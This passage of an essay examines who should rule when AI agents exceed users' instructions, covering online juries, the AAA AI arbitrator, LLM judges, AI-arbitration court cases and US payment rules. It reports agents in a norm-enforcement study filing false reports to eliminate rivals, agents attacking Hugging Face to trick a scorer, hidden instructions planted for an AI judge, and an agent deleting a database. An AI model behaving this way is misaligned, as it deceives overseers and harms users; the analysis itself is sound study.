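In 2021, a Mexican court enforced an arbitration award that relied on a Kleros vote. The parties to a property lease had agreed on a human arbitrator, who put their dispute to a Kleros jury and wrote its answer into an ordinary award. Because the court was enforcing the arbitrator's award, it did not have to decide whether the jury's vote would have been enforceable by itself.

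Hochgürtel argues that it would not. Arbitrators have to look for the best-justified answer, while Kleros and UMA reward voters for predicting one another. The voters also don't deliberate or give reasons. On this view, a voter who guesses the correct result still hasn't judged anything. Hochgürtel adds that people seldom bring a dispute to a decision-maker when the answer is obvious, so voters will often have no Schelling point. Where one exists, it may be a shared prejudice, which Hochgürtel calls a "phony focal point".

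Kleros's founders had already answered part of this. Lesaege and colleagues accept that a dispute may have no single answer that stands out, but say some answers will still seem more likely than others. They write that no procedure is right every time, and that Kleros works as long as honest jurors earn more than they lose. *Decentralized justice* adds that the system was never meant to depend on jurors' morals, because the payments should make honesty the profitable choice.

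Hochgürtel's claim that disputes seldom have obvious answers is too broad. In more than half of UMA's votes, voters found that the proposal was premature, and people do bring weak claims when they have money to recover. But Kleros's reply shows only that jurors will converge on some answer. For the $25 fee, they might converge on the room rate because hotels advertise it, or on splitting the fee in half because that looks fair, and neither reason has much to do with what the firm told its agent.

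### A jury for the hotel booking

Kleros gives jurors a short written policy, which would also suit complaints about agents. Its *Policy writing guide* recommends including explicit examples of difficult cases and, in most disputes, giving jurors only two options. The hotel complaint would therefore need separate votes on the fee, the refund and the distance.

Combining the questions of whether a fee counted and how much to refund, or offering several amounts, can distort the result. Suppose seven jurors choose between no refund, the $42 over the cap and the full $75 in fees. Three vote for no refund, two for $42 and two for $75. The firm gets no refund, although four of the seven jurors wanted to give it some money. The jury should first vote on whether the fee counted and then, if it did, on the amount.

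Staged appeals would also work well, because a small jury could settle routine complaints cheaply and only the difficult ones would need more people. As in arbitration, the provider should bear most of the cost of a small claim, including the first appeal. Publishing the results would give later users a record of past decisions, which they don't get from confidential arbitration, although an employee's travel plans should not go on a permanent public blockchain.

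A bigger problem is that Kleros jurors see only the evidence the parties choose to submit and can't order anyone to produce a log. A written policy could partly fix this by telling jurors to assume that the agent saw the $25 fee if its provider withholds the record. The policy would not help if the provider submitted only the favourable parts of a log, because the jurors might not know that anything was missing.

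Jurors in agent disputes should also have no financial interest in the outcome. Random selection makes it harder for someone with such an interest to get onto a particular jury, but Kleros jurors are anonymous, so a provider's employees could stake tokens and wait for complaints about their own product. Checking jurors' identities would prevent the easiest version of this, but it would also remove the anonymity that attracts some people to these systems.

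Jurors would also need to give reasons. If they voted 2–1 that the fee didn't count, the firm couldn't tell whether they had read "$200 a night" as the room rate or had overlooked the fee, so it wouldn't know how to word its next instruction. Two sentences from each juror would be enough, but Kleros would still pay them for their votes, whatever they wrote.

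## Can an AI system be the judge?

Online juries cost less than arbitrators, but AI agents act too fast and too often for people to read every case. One misconfigured purchasing agent could accept 12,000 contracts in a weekend. If a monitor flags 1,089 tasks and a reviewer spends half an hour on each, the review takes almost 14 working weeks. An arbitrator who charges $400 an hour would use up the hotel firm's $42 in about six minutes. A language model could read the same file in seconds, which is why Stone's ADRP sends disputes over purchases of up to $1,000 to AI panels.

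### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the first AI arbitrator from a major institution on 3 November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and both parties have to opt in.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure. The parties file their claims and evidence, and each checks that the AI system has summarised its case accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, the developers trained the system on the association's past construction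 awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

Letting the parties check the summary is a good safeguard, because the hotel firm could object if the system had turned "refundable" into "flexible" before it began to reason. The training is less reassuring for a case like the firm's, because professionals usually draft construction contracts at length, while the firm typed one sentence.

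In a 2025 fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20–25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's claim that a case can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right.

There is little public information about how much the system has been used. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), a short item written with AI assistance, mentions a first official case by March 2026. The association expects to extend the tool to larger and more complex cases, including consumer and employment disputes. Before it does, it should publish how often human arbitrators change the drafts. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers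 barely read them. The association could find out which by giving reviewers practice drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many errors they catch.

### Judges that check agents against written rules

Researchers have also built AI judges to enforce rules on other AI systems. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) placed groups of agents in three simulations: advertising products, competing to answer chatbot users, and fishing a shared lake. Each simulation had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims. Agents could report one another, and a reported agent could lose its place for the rest of the run.

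The judge in these simulations receives the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. It is instructed to return 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 if there is no violation. Only a score of 1 counts against the agent.

Counting only clear violations makes sense when the penalty is removal, since removing an innocent agent does a lot of harm. The same instruction would be unfair in a refund claim, where a mistake costs either side the same $42. If a judge gave the $25 fee a score of 0.5, the firm would get no refund, even though it has the better reading of its cap. A refund dispute scored 0.5 should go to a person.

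The prompt also instructs the judge to avoid "making assumptions about the broader context or unstated norms", which is close to the four-corners rule. The judge might therefore ignore the firm's travel policy and earlier bookings. A provider that wanted to use this judge for complaints about mandates would have to supply that background and ask the judge to consider it.

Ye and Steinhardt used a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to label violations for their own analysis, and they also gave it the agents' reasoning. They then compared its labels with those of a stronger OpenAI model, gpt-5.4.

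| Simulation | Agents | Both found a violation | Only gpt-5-mini did | Only gpt-5.4 did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 896 | 258 | 17 | 83 | 88.8% |
| Chatbots | 887 | 438 | 60 | 110 | 80.8% |
| Fishing | 480 | 254 | 8 | 81 | 81.5% |

The smaller model missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violations that the stronger one found, so Ye and Steinhardt describe their violation rates as conservative. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because gpt-5.4 had more detailed rules and read whole transcripts. Agreement between two models from one company is weak evidence that either is right, because they may make the same mistakes.

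### Experiments with models as interpreters

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made an early case for using language models to read contracts. They took the original agreements from well-known contract cases and used models to estimate what the disputed words meant, how ambiguous they were and how much weight a piece of outside evidence deserved. They argued that courts could estimate the parties' intentions cheaply this way, without choosing between a strict reading of the text and an expensive inquiry into its background. These case studies don't provide an error rate, and the models' training data may have included discussions of the cases.

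Some judges have also experimented with AI. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" mean. Supporters think that a model can approximate how most people would read a text, and that using one stops judges from choosing whichever dictionary suits them. Critics doubt that the answers are reliable.

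*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models by asking them yes-or-no questions about whether a legal term covered a situation, varying the prompts and comparing the answers with human judgments. Some models gave nearly the same answer whatever the situation was. The correlation with human judgments was moderate at best, and strongest in larger models trained to follow instructions. Even GPT-4's answers could be unstable. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is a reason to test current models for the same fault, but not evidence that they have it.

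Models also did badly on a harder task, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025). Their factual accuracy averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

A newer model did much better where the law was clear. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a legal problem that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This suggests that a current model could reliably apply a rule such as "no new accounts", though it doesn't show that a model can choose well between two sensible readings of "$200 a night".

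The choice of model can also change the result. In the test on disputed Polymarket questions, some models matched UMA's votes much more often than others. If the parties can choose the judge after the dispute begins, each will want the model that favours its side.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which people and models graded essays from the Thai bar exam, provides the most relevant result for unclear mandates. Where the grading rules settled how to grade an answer, all 29 graders met the study's threshold for agreement. But the rules did not specify how to treat an answer that left out the decisive citation. Some human examiners thought the omission mattered only within a grade tier and put such answers at T7, while others thought it determined the tier and put them at T4. Both readings were coherent, but the models overwhelmingly adopted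 the one that most of the humans preferred.

When AI models agree more than people do, their agreement could hide an ambiguity that the adjudicator needs to know about. In *Ireland v Livingston*, disagreement among the judges helped to show that the letter was ambiguous. A 10–0 vote by AI models on the $25 fee would suggest that the firm's words had only one meaning, even if people were split 60–40. According to the study, choosing an AI judge because it agrees most with a human panel also builds in the majority's reading.

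A better test would be to ask several hundred people what typical instructions mean, then put the same questions to current models in many wordings. The best judge would be the model that called a question close when people split 60–40 on it. No published study seems to have done this for instructions to AI agents.

### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

Suppose the hotel agent took "$200 a night" to mean the room rate because most hotel advertising in its training data quotes prices that way. A judge built on the same model may make the same assumption and find no breach. The provider could then report that an independent review had cleared its agent, although the judge had repeated the agent's mistake.

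*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with similar architectures had more errors in common. But larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a judge from a different company than the agent's only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

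In the main runs of the norm-enforcement experiments, the agents and the judge that checked reports both came from Alibaba's Qwen family. This is a concern because the shared family could make the judge more lenient, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test whether it did.

A mixed panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose three AI judges each misread 20% of instructions. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong in

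3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of cases. If all three always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, exactly as often as one judge. If half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot that all three share and the rest are independent, the figure is about 13%. A provider should therefore publish how often its judges are wrong together, not only how often each is wrong. It can measure this with past disputes that people have decided, including some that the agent's own model got wrong.

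### Favour towards familiar prose

A model may also prefer text that resembles its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. Those models are old, but a provider can easily repeat the test on a current one.

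In the hotel dispute, the provider might submit a fluent explanation written by its agent, while the firm's owner sends a short, irritated complaint. To keep style from influencing the ruling, the provider or arbitrator can give the judge a blinded record, which omits the names of the model and the companies and presents both sides' evidence in the same plain format. It could list, for example, the time of each step, the page the agent opened and the price on that page.

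Hiding the agent's reasoning trace from the judge may remove the best evidence that the agent noticed the fee. A sensible compromise is to have the judge rule in two stages. It would first use the firm's words, settings and past bookings to decide what the instruction meant, without seeing what the agent booked or why. It would then see the action log and the trace, and decide whether the booking fitted that meaning and whether any misreading was excusable. An eloquent trace could then affect only the second decision.

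### Parties who write for the model

Anyone who knows that a model will read the file can try to influence the model. In the norm-enforcement experiments, some agents learned to file false reports although nobody had taught them to. Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Some stated openly in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate competitors. When every report led to removal, rule-abiding agents disappeared nearly as fast as the others in the advertising and chatbot simulations.

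Adding a judge to check the reports helped in most settings. Ye and Steinhardt scored each system on how well it removed violators without removing innocent agents, where 1 is no better than chance. With the fine-tuned agents, checking raised the score from 1.33 to 1.89 in advertising and from 1.10 to 1.89 in the chatbot simulation. But in the fishing simulation, when the bad agents had explicit orders to weaponise reports, the score was 0.92 with or without the judge. The judge was a very small model, chosen because it was cheap to run, so a stronger one might have done better. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that tried to manipulate the judge directly.

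An agent might try to trick an AI judge, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to do with an automatic scorer. A hotel or a user could also try, for instance by hiding an instruction to the judge in a web page or document that becomes part of the evidence.

Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent remedy was to give less weight to agents that had filed false reports before. Each agent has a reputation,

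(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that the judge upheld, f is the number the judge rejected, and k sets how heavily a rejected report counts. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. Because each false report costs more than the last, an agent can't keep a good reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and agent type.

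Reputation would be useful against companies that file thousands of complaints, but the hotel firm may complain only once. Treating a reasonable claim that fails as a false one would also be unfair, so only claims with invented facts should lower a user's standing.

A fixed prompt gives further protection. The provider would publish the judge's instructions before any dispute, so that neither side could choose wording that suited it. The instructions would include a rule to treat anything the parties submit as evidence and never as a command. Since models don't always follow such rules, ordinary code should extract the price, the fee and the refund terms from the hotel's records before the judge sees them.

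### Reasons that may not explain the ruling

An AI judge's written reasons, like an agent's reasoning trace, may not reflect how it actually reached its decision. A judge could favour the provider because the provider's submission came first, then justify the ruling with a plausible argument about room rates.

As with an agent, an investigator can test an AI judge's stated reasons by changing one thing and running the case again, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator. If the judge's stated reason is that hotel fees come from another budget under the firm's travel policy, removing the policy from the file should change the ruling. The investigator can also swap the order of the submissions or reword the question, and the ruling should stay the same. If rewording the question changes the ruling, the case should go to a person.

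Either side should also be able to appeal to a person. If 1,000 users made claims and one in ten appealed, a reviewer who spent half an hour on each appeal would need 50 hours, instead of the 500 needed to hear every claim. But appeals catch only the mistakes that the losing side notices, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the rulings nobody appealed. The reviewer should decide each of these cases before reading the model's reasons, because persuasive reasons could sway the reviewer too.

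### Does an award made with AI stand?

On 22 April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because of how the arbitrator had used AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the decision, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the first publicly reported ruling of its kind. A clinic had claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, and every legal citation in the award was fictitious.

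The court first asked whether the arbitrator had violated the procedure the parties were entitled to. As the Commercial Litigation Blog explains, parties who choose an arbitrator choose that person's judgment, so the arbitrator must decide the case and write the reasons personally. The court then weighed how serious the breach was and how it might have affected the award. It accepted that arbitrators may use AI much as they use a research assistant, and that minor use need not invalidate an award. But in this case, the only authorities supporting the reasoning were invented.

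The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the citations played no part in his decision. The court had inferred from them that he had delegated the decision, so unchecked AI citations can make a person's own reasoning look machine-generated.

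The best-known US case ended before any court reached the question. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), John LaPaglia asked the US District Court for the Southern District of California to set aside an arbitration award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly handed his role to AI. LaPaglia had claimed about $3,267 from Valve, which runs the Steam games store, for prices he said were unlawfully high. The arbitrator combined LaPaglia's case with those of 22 other people, held a two-week hearing and rejected all of LaPaglia's claims in January 2025.

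LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI was weak. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces both sides' arguments. LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that had no source in the record, including one about horror content on the games platform Roblox. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI. Facts from outside the record are a legitimate reason for suspicion, but ChatGPT's opinion adds almost nothing, because people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs.

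On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. A federal court can't hear such a petition just because the Federal Arbitration Act governs it. LaPaglia needed another basis, such as a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000, but he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award on 30 June 2025. Because the federal court ruled only on jurisdiction, *LaPaglia* settles nothing about AI, and there is no sign of an appeal. The ruling does suggest that challenges to awards in small agent disputes will usually go to state courts.

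California has since enacted SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which should take effect in January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment. An earlier version, shown in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), would have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award even when AI helped, but legislators removed that sentence.

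The Act may rule out the American Arbitration Association's tool in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) reached that conclusion about an earlier version of the bill, and the final text kept the ban on delegation. The association could answer that its human arbitrators make every decision and use the tool's draft as they would a clerk's memo. That answer would be more credible if the arbitrators formed their own view before reading the draft. The ban doesn't cover ordinary code that compares a price with a limit, because such code generates no content.

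Federal law may limit what California can do. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. He also doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough to overturn a US award. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University points out that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might favour parties who chose an AI arbitrator. But she questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

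Other countries have different rules. Mayer Brown notes that only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator in France, so an award by software alone would fail there. In England, a party challenging an award for serious irregularity must also show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so invented citations that did not affect the result might not be enough.

The hotel firm may not need an award. The provider could promise in its terms to pay any refund that an AI judge approves, while leaving the user free to take a rejected claim to an arbitrator or a small-claims court. That would be an ordinary contractual promise, so rules about who may serve as an arbitrator should not prevent it.

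## Who should rule?

A provider that promises to pay every refund its AI judge approves has a conflict of interest, because it picks the judge, writes the judge's instructions and pays when the customer wins. Few people would object to this in a dispute over $42, provided a customer whose claim fails can take it elsewhere, but they would object strongly if the agent had deleted their company's database.

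Here is roughly how the provider compares with the other candidates on a complaint like the hotel firm's.

| Who rules | Independence | Access to evidence | Competence | Cost | Power to bind | Public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | None | Its own messages and bills | Knows what it wanted, which may differ from what it wrote | Almost nothing | Can drop the agent, can't order a refund | None |
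| Provider | Low, since it may have to pay | Nearly everything | Strong on the software | Very low | Can pay refunds and change the product | Rare |
| Bank or card network | Mixed, since a bank may bear the loss | The payment, seldom the instruction | Strong on fraud, weak on wording | Low for the customer | Can reverse a payment | None |
| Court | High | Can order disclosure | Strong on meaning, needs experts on software | High, except in small-claims courts | Anyone properly sued | Usual |
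| Arbitrator | Good, if neither side controls the choice | Can order the parties to disclose | The parties can choose for it | High unless the provider pays | Only those who agreed | Rare |
| Online jury | Doubtful if jurors can bet on the result | Only what the parties submit | Uneven | Low | Money already on deposit | Votes without reasons |
| AI judge | Depends on who sets it up | Only the file it receives | Good on clear rules, unproven on close ones | Very low | Only by agreement | Possible |
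| Regulator | High, though politics can intrude | Can compel it | Strong on patterns | Free to the user, who may never get a hearing | Companies, subject to the courts | Common |
| Outside investigator | Depends on funding and terms of access | Whatever the company allows | Strong on the software | Very high | None | Common |

The candidates that can see the most evidence tend to have a stake in the outcome. A court or regulator has no stake in the hotel booking and can demand the provider's records, but it will not open a large inquiry over $42. The METR and Redwood investigators saw far more at OpenAI than most courts would, but only by invitation, and they could not order anyone to pay.

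The firm is a poor judge of whether it is owed a refund, because an objective reading of the mandate doesn't depend on what the firm privately meant. But the firm should decide whether to keep using the agent, and it can cancel the subscription or lower the card limit without a ruling from anyone else.

Small-claims courts are cheap and independent, issue binding rulings, and can be used without a lawyer. The tribunal in *Moffatt* heard a claim over a few hundred Canadian dollars and published its reasons. But such courts rarely order a company to search through its logs, so they work best when the conversation and the bill contain most of the evidence, as with the hotel fee.

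### How a bank handles a disputed payment

Many people with a bad purchase complain to their bank first. The bank works out whether the complaint is about fraud, such as a stolen card, or about the merchant, such as goods that never arrived. If the customer paid by card, the bank can reverse the payment through the card network (a chargeback). The merchant's bank may answer with receipts or delivery records, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

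The hotel firm objects to what its own agent chose, so its complaint fits neither heading. Nobody stole the card, and the hotel supplied the room it had advertised. Neither bank has a copy of the sentence about $200. Speakers discussed this gap in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

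### Debit payments under Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the text with official comments. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.

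A large exception covers anyone the customer gave the card or code to. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official comment, the customer is "fully liable" when such a person, for example a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given.

Suppose a woman lends her sister a debit card to buy $50 of groceries, and the sister spends $300. The woman is liable for the whole $300. If she then tells the bank to stop accepting payments from her sister, the bank is liable for anything the sister spends after that.

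A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50 in unauthorized payments, but that amount can rise if they wait. The bank can charge the customer only if it gave the required disclosures and a way to identify the customer, according to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. In a lawsuit, the bank also has to prove that the customer authorized the payment. If an agent made the payment, the bank may need little more than a record showing that the customer connected the agent to the account.

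None of this helps the hotel firm, because Regulation E protects only natural persons and accounts they hold mainly for household purposes.

### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Regulation Z has a broader test. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* treats a use of the card as unauthorized if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. The hotel firm is covered because a business counts as a cardholder. However, a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms.

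| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Debit cards and other electronic transfers | Credit cards |
| Who is protected | Consumers | Consumers and businesses |
| Authority that defeats the claim | Actual | Actual, implied or apparent |
| Someone the customer allowed to pay exceeds the authority given | The customer pays until the bank is told | The same |

America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* calls the credit card limits "much more expansive" than those in Regulation E. That is true when a stranger uses the card. When an agent exceeds its mandate, the last row matters most, and there the two regulations have the same rule. The firm let its agent pay for a hotel room, so it would probably owe its card company the full $642 even if the agent exceeded the cap.

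The tests can differ when the customer never authorized anyone to pay. In a federal appeal reproduced on FindLaw, an employee called Moore ran up charges on a corporate American Express card. Both sides accepted that she had no actual or implied authority, so the company's protection depended on whether she had apparent authority. The court held that the company could create apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills. A firm that pays for its agent's unexpected purchases month after month could lose its protection in the same way. The $50 cap on a cardholder's liability does not apply when the user had apparent authority, as the court explained in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, on Justia.

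Regulation Z also requires a card company to conduct a reasonable investigation before it makes the cardholder pay for a disputed use of the card. The official comment lists eight possible steps, such as checking past purchases, delivery addresses, signatures and police reports. A booking by an agent that really was working for the cardholder would easily pass most of these checks. Only the eighth step, asking what the cardholder knows about the authority of whoever used the card, comes close to addressing the mandate. The card company could make this step useful by asking for the instruction and the agent's log.

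Under one comment that looks more promising for the firm, the cardholder owes nothing if someone "without authority to do so" orders over the internet with only the card number. The firm could argue that its agent had no authority to book this room. The card company would reply that the comment on people who exceed their authority fits the case better, and would probably be right.

### Do these rules cover software?

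Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, but the company that provides it is an organization. Read literally, the regulation leaves a customer with the loss whether or not the provider holds her card details. If she gives the provider her details, she has authorized it to pay, and she bears the loss when the agent exceeds her instructions. If the agent runs on her own laptop and the provider never holds the details, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself with a tool.

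A court might still resist that result, because the official comment was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, whom the customer knows and can judge for herself. She can't judge a commercial product in the same way. Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes about banking, warns that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability" under Regulation E. That increase seems most likely where a criminal has taken over the agent, since the regulation treats payments by someone who got the card or code through fraud as unauthorized.

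US regulators have not settled who should decide whether an AI agent violated its mandate. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, said in an interview that the payments consultancy TSG reposted, "The rules here are not fully formed yet." Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

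Banks have started to act before this question is settled. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks detect and remove outside agents acting in customers' accounts. In November, Wells Fargo changed its online terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). A bank can't remove Regulation E rights by contract, so for consumers the new wording may do little more than restate the rule about people who exceed their authority. The wording would matter more if the bank used it to reject claims about hijacked agents. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether such policies unfairly push liability onto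 customers.

Visa and Mastercard have issued new rules or guidance for agent payments. Visa's rules require a company that lets users place orders through agents to register with the network, authenticate each user's instruction and establish a "defensible chain of authorization", according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). These are conditions for making payments, and neither network seems to have published a separate dispute category for agents that exceed their instructions. The chain could still be valuable evidence if it preserves the user's own words and not just a spending limit, since, as Wagman points out, authorizing an agent to spend does not authorize it to judge.

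Businesses that pay by bank transfer have less protection. Goodwin explains that under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of US state commercial law, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A firm should therefore think carefully before giving an agent the codes used in such a procedure.

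### Should the provider bear the loss?

At the Clearing House conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. One good reason is that the provider can test its agent on thousands of bookings and correct a mistake for every customer at once, while the hotel firm can only word its next instruction more carefully. Another is that the provider can spread the cost of rare errors across its customers through its prices. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. For a consumer product, the provider has usually at least designed the instructions and controlled the evidence.

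The opposing case rests on the user's choice to use the agent. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applies Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems made of independent actors. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an offer or output is responsible for accepting it. The agent software is responsible for acting on the model's suggestion, the agent's owner is responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain.

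This argument is strongest when the user could have refused. If the hotel agent showed the $25 fee on an approval screen and an employee clicked "yes", the firm has little reason to complain. The argument is weak in cases like PocketOS, where the agent deleted a database in nine seconds and the user had no chance to stop it. Burgess also wants the agent to shield users from harm, and accepts that negligent policies could shift the blame. His principle supports holding users responsible for some of the harm, but much less than all of it.

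Making providers pay for every error would also have drawbacks, especially for small providers. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by the lawyer Natasha Blycha and colleagues, warns that strict liability could deter people from using agents if the companies that deploy them have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

The attorney's proposal also leaves open the hard question of whether the software exceeded its instructions, which someone has to decide before anyone can make the provider pay. For "$200 a night", that is the whole dispute. The fairest division is for the provider to pay unless its agent's misreading meets the standard for being excused, in which case the user should bear the cost.

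Banks could end up paying regardless of which argument is better. The trade magazine Digital Transactions describes the earlier fights over refunds on Zelle, a US payment service, and over scams that trick customers into sending money themselves. Public pressure changed what people expected of banks. In Britain, payment firms had to start refunding most victims of such scams in October 2024, a year after the UK Supreme Court ruled against Mrs Philipp. If losses from agents grow quickly, legislators may again make the bank pay because it is the easiest company to reach, and leave it to recover the money from the provider.

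### The provider as judge of its own product

The provider knows more about the agent than anyone else. It holds most of the records and can see whether other customers recently had the same problem. For a plain error, such as a booking for the wrong weekend, it could confirm the complaint and pay the customer within minutes.

The provider's conflict of interest comes less from single refunds than from having to admit a pattern of errors. Suppose the agent overlooked compulsory fees for 10,000 customers, each of whom lost $42, and 200 of them complained. Refunding those 200 costs $8,400, but admitting that the agent misreads price caps could cost $420,000. The provider therefore has a reason to refund everyone who complains while finding nothing wrong with its product. That would satisfy the customers who complained, but the other 9,800 would never hear about the error.

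Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejects the argument that a finding against an agent is not a finding against its provider, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). California has a similar rule for lawsuits under AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI itself caused the harm, according to Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The California rule removes that defense but doesn't divide the loss between a provider and the business that used its agent, since both could be defendants.

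Ferguson has not always favoured holding developers liable. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for the possibility that other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible if liability depends on who acts, since someone else has to post a fake review, while a booking agent makes the booking itself.

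If the agent's act counts as the company's act, a provider that rules on its agent is judging its own conduct. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure". She was talking about policing a whole industry, though. Shops judge their own customers' complaints every day, and it works tolerably well because the sums are small and unhappy customers can leave.

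A provider can reasonably rule on a claim first, as long as its ruling is final only when the customer wins. If it rejects the claim, it should hand over the log and its reasons for the next adjudicator to use. It should also publish how many complaints it received and upheld on each kind of issue, to reveal patterns of complaints that quiet refunds would otherwise hide.

### When the agent harms outsiders

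A ruling between the principal and the provider can't settle what either owes to others. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by Competition Policy International, points out that contracts between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators".

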